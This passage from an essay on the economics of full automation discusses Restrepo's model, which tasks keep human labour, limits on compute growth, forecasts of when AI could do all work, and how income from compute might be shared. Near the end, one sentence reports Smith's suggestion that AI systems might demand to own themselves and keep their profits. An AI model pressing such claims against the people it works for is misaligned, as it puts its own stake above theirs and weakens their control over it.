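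Sport is more likely to keep needing human labour. Thompson and colleagues find it hard to imagine compute replacing athletes, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. They add that this wouldn't stop economic growth. The economy can expand without more or better football, as long as machines can do enough of the other tasks.

Restrepo argues that even for work that needs a human touch, "quantity has a quality all its own". He asks readers to imagine an AI therapist that does everything the world's best therapists do, knows its patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour. He asks whether they would still insist on a human, or keep a sick child from a superb AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. If enough compute can make up for what is missing, the task merely has a high α. A person may keep the job because replacing them costs too much, but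 their pay is still capped.

The reply works better for therapists and doctors than for athletes. People see therapists and doctors to get better, and although many patients now prefer a human, a much better result might change their minds. People watch marathons to see other people run, so a faster machine would be no substitute. This matters for O'Reilly's argument because the strongest cases for needing a person mostly involve work other than problem-solving.

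The economist Alex Imas expects work valued for its human element to employ many people. In *What will be scarce?*, he calls this work the "relational sector" and predicts that workers will move into it, just as 40 per cent of the American workforce once moved off farms. Fortune (2026) reports that he and Kristof Madarasz found people would pay roughly twice as much for the same product after learning that a random group of others couldn't buy it. In follow-up work with Graelin Mandel, the premium was much smaller when AI had helped make the product, apparently because people thought anything AI makes can easily be copied.

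These experiments are evidence that people value exclusivity and that AI reduces it. They don't show what share of a much larger income people would spend on other people's work. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Imas whether services people provide to each other could ever be a big part of the economy. If everyone always spent a fifth of their income on such services, and most of that money went to wages, labour's share couldn't fall far below a fifth. But if most income went to the owners of compute, those owners would have to be the main customers.

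Catalini and colleagues answer Restrepo that humans "will indeed be missed". They think people will be essential for setting goals, checking results, accepting liability and giving work meaning. Without enough human checking, they argue, AI would produce things that look useful but aren't, wasting the economy's capital. But checking is also a task, and under the first premise machines can do it, so their objection is to the premise. Liability is different, because a law can require a human to answer for a decision, though one person might then answer for the work of a great many machines.

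### If compute stops growing

Some critics focus on the second premise. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, starts from the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that skills people find effortless, such as walking and handling objects, can take far more computing than mathematics or logic. If an essential physical task needs more compute than the world will ever have, people keep doing some of it. If machines can never do the task at all, and it always accounts for half of spending, workers always receive half of all income.

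Bara says this lets some tasks cost more to automate than others, but α already varies from task to task in Restrepo's model. Giving up one of the two premises is what changes the result. In Bara's own numerical example, where compute keeps growing and no task is impossible, machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92, and labour's share falls first to a half and then to zero.

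These dates deserve little weight. The example uses the estimated number of operations the world's AI chips can perform in a second as the total for a year. It also includes only about half a million full-time workers. With a full year's compute and a world workforce of nearly four billion, machines would take over the physical work after about 50 years.

Compute may grow more slowly than it has. Thompson and colleagues report that ordinary processors' performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013. The parallel chips used for AI kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for some of the slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware.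 Most of the progress, however, came from spending more on compute, and that spending can't outgrow the economy for ever.

Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that, even if the cost of automation halved every year, it would still make sense for decades to employ people for tasks that computer vision can already do. Such a slow transition could matter more to people alive today than the final state of the economy.

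A shortage of rare minerals could also hold back growth, but the main beneficiaries would be the minerals' owners. Thompson and colleagues add that Restrepo's model leaves out the shift in spending towards services such as health care and education as incomes rise. That shift would raise demand for nurses and teachers if people still did those jobs, but only for compute if machines did them.

They also suggest that people whose basic needs are met may want creative or interesting work for its own sake. Full automation would then take away something people value, unless AI could offer other, equally fulfilling activities. This is a good reason to keep some work, though mainly for the workers' own benefit.

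### Forecasts of full automation

In November 2026, informed people disagreed by more than a decade about when machines might be able to do everything. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the latest forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They also expect that sometime in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

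Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of these forecasters had put the chance of such AI researchers before 2029 at only 50 per cent. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. A forecast that moves so far in response to one assessment could move back after another, although several simpler methods the group tried also pointed to 2027 or 2028.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) also shortens his forecast. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said "at least the better part of a decade".

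In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He sees about a 20 per cent chance that rapid self-improvement will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 per cent. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself very quickly with a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to make it likely, but both agree that a plan is needed even if Erdil's odds are right.

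The dates refer to different events. White-collar work excludes most of what electricians and care aides do, while Restrepo's definition of AGI includes it. Erdil expects AI to control robots that can do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed by the end of 2027, but a care aide's work is much harder to automate than those jobs.

### Being missed and being paid

Restrepo ends his paper by discussing what work means to people. He writes that it has given them an income and the knowledge that their efforts made society better off and that others would notice if they stopped. In the AGI world, he writes, "we would not be missed," whereas the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today.

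In the small economy, when machines can do only desk work, output falls by 29 per cent if half the people stop working and to zero if everyone stops. In the last row of the table, output falls by only 0.5 per cent if half stop and by 1 per cent if everyone does. Nobody's pay has fallen below its original level, but hardly any output depends on people's work. Individuals could still miss each other's work. For example, regular customers would notice if their favourite café closed, even though the economy would not shrink much.

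At that stage, compute earns 10,000 and the 100 workers together earn 100. If everyone owned an equal share of the compute, each would have an income of 101. If one person owned all of it, that person would receive more than 10,000 and everyone else 1. A 10 per cent tax on the income from compute, shared equally, would pay each person 10, or ten times their wage. As Fradkin observes, people whose labour is almost worthless need not be poor if they have an income from capital.

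Restrepo mentions that governments could spread the income by taxing it and paying everyone a universal income, or by treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. Such a rich economy could easily afford either, so the difficulty is political. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI firms could gain overwhelming political power. Workers might then receive even less than the market value of their labour, and the owners could block the transfers that everyone else depends on. Smith raises the possibility that AI systems will one day demand to own themselves and keep their profits.

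Workers could also buy a share of the machines while their wages still allow it, as some already do through pension funds. Edhan and Hellman show why this may not give workers lasting influence. Workers' savings now fund part of automation, but once machines and other capital earn enough, their owners can fund further automation from that income alone. In Edhan and Hellman's model, investors may start to rely less on workers' savings even while those savings are still useful. Workers would then lose their importance as savers as well as producers, so they can probably bargain more effectively over ownership before that happens.
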